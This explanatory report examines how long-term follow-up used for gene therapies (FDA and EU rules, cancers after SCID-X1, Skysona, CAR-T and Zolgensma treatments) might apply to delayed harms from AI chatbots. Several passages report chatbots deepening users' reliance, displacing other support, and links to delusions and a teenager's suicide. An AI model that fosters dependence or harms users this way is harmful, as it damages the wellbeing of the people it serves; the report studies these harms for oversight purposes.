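# Long-Term Follow-Up for AI Harms That Appear Years After Release

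## What is long-term follow-up, and why consider it for AI?

Long-term follow-up means observing people repeatedly, according to a plan, for years after they receive a medical product, whether or not anyone has complained. It is best known in gene therapy, where doctors and manufacturers may observe a patient for up to fifteen years after a single treatment because some possible harms, especially cancer, can take that long to appear.

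Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread much faster than any gene therapy. Around half of American adults and 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026). Yet Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, wrote that much of what is known about the effects comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. If chatbots and similar systems do harm that takes years to show, such as dependence, loss of skill or effects on how children develop, short studies will miss it. Medicine is a natural place to look for a method because it already has one for slow harms.

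### Why one dose can do harm years later

Most medicines leave the body, so a patient who reacts badly can stop taking them. A gene therapy treats disease by altering the genetic instructions in a patient's cells, for example by adding a working copy of a gene or editing the DNA at a chosen place. To carry a new gene into the cells, manufacturers use a vector, a biological delivery vehicle that is often a modified virus. Some vectors insert the gene into the patient's own chromosomes, a step called integration. Every time such a cell divides, its descendants inherit the insertion, so the patient cannot end the exposure by stopping treatment.

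The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these products, describes the danger in its guidance for manufacturers, *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020). Integration is generally not directed to a particular site, so the new gene can land inside an important gene and disrupt it. It can also land near a proto-oncogene, a normal gene that can drive cancer when it becomes too active, and switch it on. Leukaemias have appeared in more than one trial. An altered cell has to survive, multiply and usually pick up further mutations before a doctor can find a leukaemia, and by then the trial's ordinary check-ups may be long over. The FDA uses the term "delayed adverse event" for an adverse event that occurs after a trial's active follow-up period has ended.

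Harm can appear long after exposure ends if the product, or the change it made, persists. The FDA considers the delayed risk of a gene therapy vector low, and long-term follow-up may be unnecessary, if the vector is given directly to the patient, does not persist in animal tests and does no genome editing. Persistence is also the property to look for in AI, because a habit, a missing skill or a piece of faulty software can outlast the chatbot conversation that produced it.

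### The vocabulary of drug safety

A handful of terms from drug safety will recur throughout, and none of them depends on the product being a drug.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | A harmful occurrence after exposure to a product, recorded whether or not the product caused it | Someone takes a new cold tablet and sprains an ankle the next day. The sprain goes on record. |
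| Exposure | Which product a person used or was subject to, how much, and over what period | "Ten cigarettes a day for twenty years", where "a smoker" would be too vague |
| Background rate | How often an event would occur without the product | Of a thousand people trying a new coffee, some would have had a headache that day anyway. |
| Passive reporting | Waiting for users, doctors or companies to report harms they happen to notice | A town council learns of potholes only when drivers phone. |
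| Registry | A standing record of who was exposed to what and when, and of what happened to them afterwards | A dentist's files show which filling each patient received, the date, and the state of the tooth at every later check-up. |
| Cohort | A defined group of people observed over time, usually beside a comparison group | A researcher tracks the children who started at one school in the same September, and the same year group at a school nearby. |

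Passive reporting is cheap and can cover a whole country. It works well when harm quickly follows use, such as a rash within an hour of taking a tablet, but badly when the harm is common and appears years later. Suppose a hypothetical product raises the yearly rate of depression from 5 in 100 people to 6 in 100. Among 100,000 users, 6,000 will be depressed that year, including 5,000 who would have been depressed without the product. Neither the users nor their doctors can tell which cases are the extra 1,000, so few will think to file a report. Researchers can detect the increase only by comparing the number of cases in a cohort of users with the number in a comparable cohort of non-users.

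### Models, releases and updates

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A company trains the model on examples, adjusting the weights until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. A model version is one fixed set of weights together with its instructions and settings. The provider is the organisation that develops the system. It releases a version by making it available outside the company, either to the public or to a deployer, such as a hospital or school, that puts it to use. An update replaces the version in service with another, which may have different weights or only different instructions. The product usually keeps its name.

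A gene therapy patient treated in 2016 still carries the same product, but someone who has talked to "the same chatbot" since 2023 has used many versions of it, some perhaps only a few weeks apart, and may not have noticed any of the changes. People can also be exposed to AI without using it themselves. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), a piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counts people whose job applications a recruiter screens with a model among those affected by AI. These applicants may never learn that a model was used, so they would not think to report a harm.

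### Four ways a harm can surface late

Late harm can arise in at least four ways, and observing it requires different things in each case.

**The harm starts late.** During the exposure and for some time after it there is nothing to find, even with perfect tests. Cancer after integration is of this kind. Ordinary drugs can also have effects long after a patient first takes them; *An Exposure Model Framework for Signal Detection based on Electronic Healthcare Data* (2024) gives antipsychotics and type 2 diabetes as an example, and models such risks with an S-shaped curve. In its standard form the curve is

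r(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(t − κ)))

where t is the time since first exposure, κ is the moment when the risk reaches half its final level, and ρ sets how steeply it climbs. With the paper's illustrative values, ρ = 1/4 and κ = 50, the risk at step 30 is still below 1 percent of its final level. At step 70 it is above 99 percent. Researchers who closed their study at step 30 would have found almost nothing, however many people they enrolled, and only a longer study would have helped them. The AI counterpart would be a teenager who spends years confiding in a companion chatbot, seems well throughout, and has trouble forming close relationships at twenty-five.

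**The harm builds up through repeated use.** Each exposure does little by itself. The FDA lists prolonged expression among the risks of gene therapy. An inserted gene that keeps producing a growth factor month after month may eventually cause uncontrolled cell growth. Dependence on a chatbot would build up in the same way. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as mental health support, argues that the usual safeguards come too late for this kind of harm, because by the time a user sets off a crisis warning, the system may already have deepened the user's reliance on it or displaced other sources of support. To detect such harm, researchers need a good measure of exposure, in hours and years, and they need to measure each person several times, because a single survey cannot distinguish someone who is getting worse from someone who was always unwell.

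**People may notice a harm long after it begins.** High blood pressure, for example, can do damage for years before anyone measures it. Similarly, a trainee who lets an AI system do the hard part of the job may lack a skill from the first year on and discover this only when the system is down. Testing trainees early against a comparison group that learned without the tool would show the gap, so waiting longer is the wrong remedy.

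**Something triggers a dormant defect.** Some gene therapies use vectors derived from viruses, such as herpesviruses, that can lie dormant in the body and reactivate later. Similarly, a coding assistant might write a flaw into a company's software that stays harmless until an attacker finds it years later. Updating the assistant would not remove the flaw, because the code is already in use elsewhere, and interviewing the assistant's users would not reveal it. Follow-up would require a record of where the assistant's code ended up, which is closer to a manufacturer's parts list than to a patient file.

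Real cases will combine these. For example, dependence can both build up and go unnoticed, and the dependent person may be the last to recognize it.

### Where the comparison between drugs and AI comes from

The idea of monitoring algorithms the way we monitor drugs began in hospitals. Monitoring medicines and preventing their adverse effects is called pharmacovigilance. In 2021 Peter Embi, a physician and informatics researcher who then headed the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for the same work on algorithms in health care. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, he had first used the word at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, when someone asked how hospitals would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. Embi (2024), a slide presentation, defines the term to cover the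 evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of adverse effects. Bias was the early concern. Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) presents continuous monitoring as a way to keep algorithms from treating some groups of patients worse than others.

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, filled in the outline with five principles from drug safety:

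- evaluating a product again after approval
- collecting case reports from anyone in contact with it
- standardising the data, so that reports from different hospitals are comparable
- investigating whether the product caused the event
- publishing the known adverse events for doctors and patients

One reason to keep studying a drug after approval is that earlier studies are too small to reliably detect rare reactions. They generally have no more than 3,000 participants, so a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing even once. Studies after approval include larger and more varied populations, cover other doses and follow patients for longer.

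Balendran and colleagues mean something different by that last item when they apply it to AI. Longer observation of a drug means seeing the same patients again, whereas they ask hospitals to test an AI system on data from later dates, other institutions and other clinical settings. They also want to hear from nurses and patients about whether the system is hard to use and what they think of it. But they would mostly track the system's performance over time, and that can stay perfect while the people who rely on the system lose a skill.

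In September 2025 the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *An ELSI for AI* in *Science*, an essay on what genetics can teach us about governing algorithms. The essay opens with incidents from that summer, including a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and the jailing of a man for more than two days after facial recognition software misidentified him, and notes that no comprehensive data exist on how often AI fails. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social implications, which the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human genetic code, set aside money to study in the 1990s. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) summarises Nelson's proposal for AI as four principles: ethical research integrated into the technical work, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence-gathering.

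Nelson's model comes from genetics, but its purpose is to get a society thinking before harm occurs, and it has little to do with the safety of gene therapy patients. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, a recorded conversation (Nelson and Green, 2026), Nelson points to the Chinese researcher who edited human genomes. Years of ethical debate had not prevented the experiment, but they allowed the international community to condemn it almost at once. Long-term follow-up, by contrast, begins after the exposure and produces a count of the people harmed.

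Other proposals are closer to long-term follow-up, and most of them borrow from drug safety's systems for reporting suspected harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI and cites the American systems for drugs and vaccines as examples. It describes such reporting as proactive, though it would still depend on people or companies noticing a problem. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) would adapt the Yellow Card scheme, through which the British public and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines, to mental health harms from chatbots. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* asks for a public register of adverse events, which, despite being called a register, would also depend on reports. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) applies the tools of drug and device regulation to AI companions more broadly.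 Stein and Dunlop want companies to share data on usage, incidents and effects on society.

Hospitals have begun to study AI systems in real use. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) analysed all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of a public chatbot in Germany. Their unit of observation was the conversation, so the results would not show a change in a user's condition a year later.

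Following people for years is a narrower demand than any of these, and more expensive. Some researchers have started to ask for it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, but these were brief accounts written after the fact, and they often left it unclear whether the person had been deluded at all. It calls for studies that enrol people in advance, observe them over time and relate their outcomes to model releases and updates. Greene-Sanders likewise suggests that Congress might fund longitudinal research, which returns to the same people over time. Neither proposes a fixed period of observation or a duty on the provider to keep watching, and as of December 2026 no published work appears to propose the gene therapy model itself for AI.

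Gene therapy follow-up depends on knowing who received the product, on the product staying the same, and on someone being responsible for observing the patient for years. It is an open question whether any version of it can work for AI systems that reach hundreds of millions of people and that their providers may replace within weeks.

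## How are gene therapy patients followed?

In the United States, sponsors, the companies or institutions that run trials, follow gene therapy patients according to guidance the FDA issued in January 2020 to replace its 2006 version. A sponsor first judges whether its product could harm people after the trial's ordinary check-ups end. If so, the FDA expects the sponsor to enrol every consenting patient who receives it in a follow-up study that can last fifteen years.

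### Which products need follow-up

The FDA lists five features of a product that can lead to delayed harm:

- **Integration.** The vector inserts its DNA into the patient's chromosomes.
- **Genome editing.** The product changes DNA at a chosen place and may also change it elsewhere by mistake, which geneticists call an off-target effect.
- **Prolonged expression.** Besides driving cell growth, a gene that stays active for years may, depending on its protein, provoke the immune system to attack the body's own tissue.
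- **Latency.** The vector can lie dormant and reactivate, as herpesviruses do.
- **Persistent infection.** Some products are live viruses or bacteria that can multiply. In a patient with a weak immune system, they may settle in the body and cause a serious infection later.

The patient's age, immune status and disease also affect the risk, as does the tissue that the product reaches. To decide whether a trial needs long-term follow-up, the sponsor works through five questions:

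1. Does the product use genome editing? If yes, the trial should include follow-up. If no, go to question 2.
2. Do technicians use the vector only on cells outside the body? If yes, go to question 4. If no, go to question 3.
3. Do animal or laboratory studies show that the product persists? If yes, go to question 4. If no, the delayed risk is low and follow-up may be unnecessary.
4. Does the vector integrate, or does the product alter the patient's genome in some other way? If yes, the trial should include follow-up. If no, go to question 5.
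5. Can the product lie dormant and reactivate? If yes, the trial should include follow-up. If no, the delayed risk is low and follow-up may be unnecessary.

In a hypothetical treatment for an inherited blood disorder, doctors collect the patient's blood-forming stem cells, technicians add a working gene with a lentiviral vector (a modified relative of HIV), and the patient receives the cells back. The product doesn't use genome editing, so the sponsor moves to question 2. Technicians use the vector only outside the body, so the sponsor skips to question 4. Lentiviral vectors integrate, so the trial should include follow-up, for a recommended fifteen years.

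The result is less clear-cut for a vector made from adeno-associated virus (AAV), which seldom inserts its DNA into chromosomes. Suppose doctors infuse such a vector directly into the patient and it persists in animals. Because it does not edit the genome, integrate to any great extent or go dormant, the sponsor ends at question 5 with a low risk. The FDA still recommends up to five years of follow-up for AAV, depending on the product. A gene that stays active for years can justify follow-up even if it never enters a chromosome.

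To answer Question 3, researchers give the product to animals, collect tissue at several later dates and look for the product's DNA using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. The FDA recommends a test that can reliably measure fewer than 50 copies per microgram of DNA. A microgram of human DNA comes from roughly 150,000 cells, so the test should find the product even if only one cell in 3,000 carries a copy. The product counts as persistent if its DNA stays above the test's threshold with no downward trend. A sponsor that does not know whether its product persists should either run the test or assume that it does, so it gains nothing by not testing.

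Sponsors can also sometimes use evidence from a similar product. The FDA gives the example of two plasmids, small rings of DNA, that carry different genes but reach the patient by the same route and in the same formulation. A published study showing that one of them does not persist may be enough for the other. In a second example, researchers had injected a product into tumours, and a new sponsor wants to give the same product through a vein. The earlier study is insufficient because the researchers did not test what happens when the product travels through the whole body. Similarly, an AI provider that wanted to rely on an earlier model version's safety record would have to argue that the differences between the versions do not matter.

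### How long, and how often

The recommended period depends mainly on the type of product.

| Type of product | What it does to the patient's DNA | Recommended follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gammaretroviral and lentiviral vectors | Insert a gene at scattered sites | 15 years |
| Transposons (DNA that an enzyme cuts out and pastes in) | Insert a gene at scattered sites | 15 years, unless the sponsor can justify less |
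| Genome editing products | Change it permanently | Up to 15 years |
| Herpesvirus vectors | Do not integrate, but can lie dormant | Up to 15 years |
| Bacterial and other microbial vectors that cause persistent infection | Do not integrate, but can remain in the body | Up to 15 years |
| AAV vectors | Seldom integrate | Up to 5 years, depending on the product |
| Plasmids, RNA, poxvirus and adenovirus vectors | Seldom integrate | Usually none |

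These are starting points, and the FDA also asks sponsors to consider when a delayed harm would probably appear, how long the patients are likely to live, and the background rate of the illnesses in question. Follow-up is less informative when patients are already very ill or have had radiation or chemotherapy, because a later cancer could have several causes.

Before treatment, the doctor responsible for the trial at a hospital (the investigator) records every disease, condition and physical abnormality that the patient already has. Without this baseline, nobody could later tell whether a nerve disorder was new. For at least the first five years, investigators also record in detail the patient's other medicines and any contact with agents that damage DNA.

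During those years a health professional examines the patient at least once a year. The visit consists of a brief history, a focused physical examination and suitable laboratory tests, such as a blood count. The investigator looks for and records:

- new cancers
- new or worsening neurological disorders
- new or worsening autoimmune or rheumatic disorders
- new blood disorders
- new infections that the product might have caused

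Each item corresponds to something the products could plausibly do. A sponsor can make the list more specific if earlier tests point to a particular danger. For example, if an editing product made off-target changes to a tumour-suppressing gene in liver cells, the sponsor might monitor patients for liver cancer. The FDA also wants reports of unexpected illnesses and hospital stays, which could reveal harms that nobody predicted. Anyone planning follow-up for a chatbot would need a similar list but would know far less about how the harms come about.

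After five years, the recommended plan still requires the investigator to contact each patient at least once a year, but a phone call or written questionnaire is enough unless earlier results show a need for more. This is cheaper and easier for patients who live far from the hospital, though a questionnaire reveals only illnesses the patient knows about. If a patient develops a fast-moving but possibly reversible illness that the product may have caused, the FDA advises more frequent checks, perhaps every three or six months.

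Much of the observation takes place outside the trial hospital. The FDA suggests that sponsors arrange for patients' own doctors and nurses to report health problems to the investigator on a standard form. Patients can keep health diaries and carry a wallet-sized card with the investigator's contact details. These arrangements resemble passive reporting, but the yearly contact gives investigators a chance to learn of illnesses that nobody reported.

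### Blood tests that can give early warning

Investigators also test patients for the product itself. The FDA generally recommends testing at least once a year until the vector's DNA is no longer detectable. For integrating vectors, it recommends testing at least every six months for the first five years and at least yearly for the next ten, or until the DNA is no longer detectable. Investigators usually choose a sample that is easy to take. If the therapy altered stem cells in the bone marrow, for example, they can test blood, because those stem cells produce blood cells.

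With an integrating vector, blood tests can also show whether one altered cell is multiplying faster than the rest. The vector inserts itself at a different place in each cell's DNA, and all of a cell's descendants inherit that place, so the insertion site identifies a whole family of cells, called a clone. Many different insertion sites in a blood sample mean that many clones are producing blood. If one site becomes common, a single clone may be taking over, as it would in the early stages of a leukaemia.

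The FDA recommends that investigators respond in steps:

1. If at least 1 percent of the cells in the sample carry the vector, analyse the pattern of insertion sites.
2. If one clone or a few clones predominate, find out exactly where the vector landed. Compare the place with databases of genes known to play a part in cancer.
3. Repeat the analysis within three months to see whether the predominant clone is still there.
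4. Monitor the patient closely for cancer if a single clone continues to predominate, if a clone's share grows over several tests, or if the vector landed in or near a gene that can cause cancer.

A predominant clone may never become a cancer, but it is a useful warning because investigators can find it while the patient still feels well. Testing for predominant clones works best in cells that divide often, live long and leave descendants in an accessible tissue. Mature liver cells normally do not divide, and sampling them requires an invasive procedure, so the FDA allows sponsors to omit the analysis for vectors that target them.

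### The annual report, and how follow-up can end early

While the trial's authorisation is in effect, the sponsor must file an annual report. The FDA recommends that it include a separate section on long-term follow-up, covering the number of patients still under observation, the tests for persistence and clones, new delayed adverse events, and evidence about their cause.

The agency's 2017 sample report describes a trial that began in October 2009 with 30 patients. Two have died, five are lost to follow-up and three have dropped out, which leaves 20. None has completed the fifteen years. Even in a sample meant to show sponsors what a good report looks like, more than a quarter of the patients have been lost to follow-up or have dropped out after about eight years.

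One patient in the sample has developed a melanoma on the ear. PCR found no vector DNA in the tumour, so the sponsor classed it as unrelated to the therapy. If an insertion had started the tumour, its cells should have carried the vector. The FDA asks sponsors to plan for such investigations, including how to obtain and preserve tissue and how to seek consent for a biopsy or autopsy. A chatbot leaves no such physical marker in its users, so researchers would have to establish cause mainly by comparing groups.

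The sponsor can propose a shorter or lighter follow-up programme if repeated tests no longer detect the vector, or if clinical results suggest no delayed risk. To do so, it presents the evidence, explains how the vector's disappearance affects the risk, consults the FDA and submits a formal amendment to the trial plan. It can also drop one test and keep the others. In the sample report, after 150 consecutive samples tested negative, the sponsor stopped testing for viruses that had regained the ability to copy themselves.

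This exception rarely applies to the blood disorder treatment described earlier. That therapy works only as long as the altered stem cells survive, so if the vector disappeared from a patient's blood, the treatment would usually have failed. Patients who benefit for life therefore remain exposed to the vector for just as long.

Reassessment can lead to more follow-up as well as less. A sponsor may have started without long-term follow-up because its product did not persist in animals. If the product is later found to persist in patients, the FDA may recommend that the sponsor start following them.

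### What the law requires

Most of this programme is advice, including the fifteen years of follow-up, the yearly examinations, the list of illnesses and the 1 percent threshold. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that sponsors may choose another approach if it satisfies the law.

Federal regulations impose a smaller set of duties on anyone running a trial. Investigators must keep adequate and accurate case histories. Before patients consent, they must be told what the research is for, how long they will take part and what risks are foreseeable. The sponsor must promptly investigate safety information and notify the FDA and all participating investigators of any serious and unexpected suspected adverse reaction. It must also file the annual report and submit changes to the trial plan. If blood tests show that one or a few clones predominate, the sponsor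 must report this too, though doing so within 30 days is only recommended.

Sponsors have good reason to follow even the advice, because they cannot treat patients in a trial without the FDA's consent. A sponsor may submit a plan with no long-term follow-up, but if the FDA concludes that patients would then face an unreasonable and significant risk, it can block the trial by placing it on clinical hold. Few companies would risk a hold to find out how far they can depart from the recommended fifteen years. Guidance for AI with the same wording would be much weaker if providers did not need anyone's permission to release a model.

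### What happens after approval

The FDA licenses gene therapies without waiting fifteen years for follow-up to finish, and companies often begin selling a product while most of the trial patients are still under observation. Follow-up therefore need not delay a release, but the first patients treated after licensing receive the product before anyone has had time to see its later effects.

The trials are also small. If none of 30 patients develops leukaemia, the true risk could be as high as 9.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 300 patients and no cases, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. Following the same 30 people for longer would reveal any late cases, but ruling out a risk of one in a hundred would require more patients.

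The FDA recommends that a company applying for a licence submit a pharmacovigilance plan, which sets out how the company will monitor the product on the market. The trial's follow-up study can continue as part of this plan. The agency may also recommend a registry of treated patients, with samples collected on a schedule and each adverse event followed until it resolves or stabilises. By law, the company must report adverse events after licensing, and must report serious and unexpected ones faster.

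When the FDA approves a gene therapy, it can require a long-term follow-up study that it would otherwise only recommend. It often requires fifteen years of follow-up, according to *Gene Therapy Follow-Up*, an article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet. In the article, Himal Thakur, an executive at the gene therapy company Bluebird Bio, complained that the required safety study can end up replicating a clinical trial, which was not the intention.

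Patients in ordinary care are harder to follow than trial participants, who have a research team to keep in touch with them. Kariyawasam-Chavez (2026) reported in *Who Should Track Gene Therapy Outcomes Long Term?* that specialists at a gene therapy meeting in Boston in November 2026 were still debating who should record what happens to patients years after an infusion.

The FDA's draft guidance *Postapproval Methods to Capture Safety and Efficacy Data* (September 2025) covers ways to gather these data. One is to use existing records, such as electronic health records, insurance claims and death registrations. These are especially useful for estimating the background rates of cancer and heart disease, since many gene therapy studies have no comparison group.

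Such records were created for treatment and billing, and the FDA warns of several weaknesses. They may lack details that matter for a rare disease, and diagnostic codes can lag behind medical practice. A patient's history may break off when the patient changes doctor or insurer, which is a particular problem for anyone following the same person for fifteen years. Even large databases may contain only a few people who received the therapy.

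A registry avoids some of these problems, because its organisers decide in advance what to record. They can include patients' own accounts of their health and the severity of their disease. The FDA considers registries particularly suitable for measuring how long a treatment keeps working, recording the growth and development of treated children, watching for cancers, and recording fertility and pregnancies among patients who had preparatory treatment such as chemotherapy. But a registry's results can be misleading if the patients who enrol differ from those who don't. The product will look more dangerous than it is if sicker patients are more likely to enrol, and safer if healthier patients are. The FDA urges companies to invite every treated patient.

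The draft also encourages collecting data remotely, through video appointments, home visits and local clinics. Patients who travel less may be more willing to stay in the study, but the company has to plan how different local doctors will record the same outcome, where a patient should go in an emergency, and who will take a tissue sample if a cancer appears. A child treated at age six will become an adult before a fifteen-year study ends, and investigators will then need that person's own consent to continue. The FDA also wants sponsors to have a funded plan in case they stop operating before follow-up is complete.

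These methods would supplement the trial follow-up and leave the 2020 recommendations in place. In *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring*, Snow and Tobolowsky (2025), two lawyers who advise on FDA rules, welcome the draft but hope experience will show that delayed harms are very rare, so that the FDA can relax a burdensome requirement. The FDA's *Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists the draft among documents the agency might complete that year. It was still a draft in mid-September 2026, according to Calcott's review of the agency's recent publications, *In Case You Missed Them*. In October the FDA added a separate draft on individualised genome editing products.

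### The European rules

American guidance recommends detailed but mostly non-binding follow-up schedules. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1394/2007* (2007) creates binding duties but does not specify how many years patients must be observed. It applies to gene therapies and to products made from engineered cells or tissues.

Under Article 14, a company applying to sell such a product must describe how it will follow up both adverse reactions and efficacy, meaning whether the treatment continues to work. Efficacy is optional in the American guidance on long-term follow-up. Where there is particular cause for concern, the European Commission must require either a risk management system or specific studies after the product reaches the market. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, had to write the detailed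 guidelines. Its guideline on follow-up and risk management, EMA (2008), took effect at the end of 2008. A wider reform of EU medicines law will amend the 2007 regulation. EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2026 as the expected start, with a transition period until 2028.

Article 15 also requires the company to be able to trace each individual product and its raw materials from their source to the hospital that uses the product. The hospital must be able to link each product to the patient who received it, and each patient to the product. The company must keep its records for at least thirty years after the product's expiry date, even if it loses its authorisation to sell the product. If the company goes bankrupt and no other firm takes over the authorisation, the records go to the EMA.

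If a patient develops leukaemia twenty years after treatment and both sets of records survive, a doctor can find out which product the patient received, and the company can identify the other hospitals that used material from the same source. Those hospitals can then contact their patients. But traceability does not require anyone to examine those patients during those twenty years, and someone still has to notice the first case. The AI equivalent would be a log of which model version each person used and when. Researchers could use it to reconstruct a person's exposure years later, but they would have to go back to the users to learn about their health or skills.

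## What has gene therapy follow-up caught, and what has it missed?

Planned follow-up has found cancers in several gene therapy trials, early enough for doctors to treat most of the patients and for researchers to redesign the vectors. It has worked less well after approval, when thousands of people may receive a product outside any trial. In November 2026, families of children treated with Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, learned from doctors and social media that some recipients had developed tumours.

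| Treatment | People treated | Cancers or tumours | Time from treatment to diagnosis | How the harm came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCID-X1 gene therapy, Paris and London | 20 | 6 leukaemias | 2 to 14 years | Planned follow-up |
| Skysona | 67 in trials | 10 blood cancers by July 2025 | 14 to 92 months in the first seven | Planned follow-up |
| CAR-T therapies | More than 27,000 doses in the US by the end of 2023 | 22 reports of T-cell cancer | 1 to 19 months in the 14 best-documented cases | Trials and passive reporting |
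| Zolgensma | More than 6,000 | 9 reports of tumours | At most seven and a half years for children treated after approval | Apparently passive reporting |

### Leukaemia in the SCID-X1 trials

Children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) are born without working T cells, a type of white blood cell, and usually die of infections in their first year without treatment. A transplant from a matched sibling works well, but fewer than one patient in five has such a donor. In 1999 the Necker Hospital in Paris began offering gene therapy as an alternative, and Great Ormond Street Hospital in London soon followed. Doctors used a gammaretroviral vector to add the missing gene to the child's blood-forming stem cells.

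In early results, five French children had no significant safety problems in 30 months of follow-up, and four British children had no serious adverse events in 29 months, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. Then, at a routine check-up 30 months after treatment, doctors in Paris found that one child's blood contained an excess of T cells descended from a single cell. The child developed leukaemia within months. By early 2003 a second French child had it too, and the French authorities suspended the trials.

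*Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* (Blanco, Izotova and colleagues, 2020) counts six leukaemias among the 20 children in the two trials. Four of the five French cases appeared between 31 and 68 months after treatment, and the fifth appeared at fourteen years. The British case appeared at two years. Chemotherapy worked in five of the six children, and one died.

Researchers used repeated blood samples to work out what had happened. *Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1* (Hacein-Bey-Abina, Fischer and Cavazzana-Calvo, 2008) reports the insertion sites in those samples. In one child, the leukaemia cells at month 33 carried two insertions, each near a different proto-oncogene. In another, the cells at month 68 carried one insertion, near a third proto-oncogene. The leukaemia cells had also acquired further mutations, which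 helps to explain why the disease took years to appear.

The treatment still greatly helped most of the children. HealthDay's *Gene Therapy Shows Benefit in Children With X-Linked SCID* reported that eight of nine patients in the French trial were alive after a median of nine years, and seven had a lasting recovery of their immune system. These results gave researchers reason to repair the method. They deleted viral sequences in the original vector that could switch on neighbouring genes, and gave the new gene a milder switch of its own. Blanco and colleagues report that the redesigned vector landed near cancer genes less often.

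None of the first nine children who received it developed leukaemia, according to *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy*. But even if the risk had stayed at six in 20, a group this small would have had about a 4 percent chance of having no cases, and researchers had followed these children for less time than the original patients. The change in where the vector inserted itself is also useful evidence, because researchers could measure it without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

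### Blood cancers after Skysona

Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited brain disease that disables and kills young boys. Its developer, Bluebird Bio, applied the lesson of SCID-X1 by using a lentiviral vector with the viral switches disabled. But to make the new gene active enough, the company added a strong promoter (the stretch of DNA that turns a gene on) that also came from a virus.

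When the FDA approved the gene therapy Skysona in September 2022, trial doctors had already found blood cancers in three of 67 boys. The FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* (Duncan et al., 2024) reported seven cases, diagnosed between 14 and 92 months after treatment. In all six patients with suitable data, the dominant clone carried an insertion at a gene associated with blood cancer. By July 2025 the count was ten, and in August the FDA restricted Skysona to boys without a suitable matched transplant donor.

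The known risk thus rose from 4 percent to 10 percent and then to 15 percent in the same 67 boys. Because doctors kept examining a fixed group, they could update the risk with each new case, and families could weigh it against the risks of a transplant. Follow-up caught these cases, but most came to light after the FDA had licensed the product.

A cancer found during follow-up may not have been caused by the therapy. In February 2021, Bluebird suspended its trials of a different gene therapy, for sickle-cell disease, after reports of cancer in two patients treated five years earlier. Further review suggested that the vector was unlikely to be the cause, according to the 2021 *Nature Medicine* editorial *Gene therapy needs a long-term approach*. The chemotherapy that prepared the patients for treatment is another possible cause.

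### T-cell cancers after CAR-T therapy

CAR-T therapy uses a patient's own T cells to attack a cancer. For the approved products, technicians use an integrating vector to add a gene for a chimeric antigen receptor (CAR), which lets the cells recognise the cancer. The FDA approved the first of these products in 2017 and required its manufacturer to follow patients for fifteen years.

In November 2023 the FDA announced an inquiry into T-cell cancers among people who had received these therapies. The worry was that an insertion had turned some of the engineered cells malignant. The reports came from both clinical trials and passive reporting after approval. The announcement did not separate the two, so nobody can credit the discovery to either method alone.

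Verdun and Marks (2024), then both senior FDA officials, gave the first figures in *Secondary Cancers after Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*. By the end of 2023, the agency knew of 22 cases after more than 27,000 doses in the United States. Laboratories had sequenced three of the cancers and found the CAR gene in the malignant cells of all three, so the treatment had probably contributed. In the 14 cases with adequate records, the cancer had appeared within 19 months of treatment.

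The FDA's inquiry came six years after the first approval, although these cancers were not especially slow to appear. They were rare, and the patients already had a blood cancer and had usually received several other treatments, so a second cancer was easy to attribute to something else. Investigators needed many patients and a laboratory test on each new tumour, and longer follow-up would not have helped much with such cases.

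In January 2024 the FDA told manufacturers to add a boxed warning about T-cell cancers. It also advised doctors to monitor patients for new cancers throughout their lives, which is longer than any study it had required.

The agency then, in June 2025, removed a different set of precautions, the special safety programmes that required hospitals to be certified before giving CAR-T therapies and to keep a particular drug on hand. These addressed severe inflammation and neurological side effects, which usually appear within days or weeks, and the FDA judged that hospitals could now manage them without the programmes. It kept the boxed warning about T-cell cancers and the fifteen-year studies, so the decision did not mean the late risk had gone away.

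### Tumours after Zolgensma

Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), an inherited disease in which nerve cells in the spinal cord die and the muscles waste away. Children under two receive a single infusion of an AAV vector carrying a working copy of the gene they lack. The vector's DNA mostly stays outside the chromosomes, so the FDA recommends up to five years of follow-up for products of this type.

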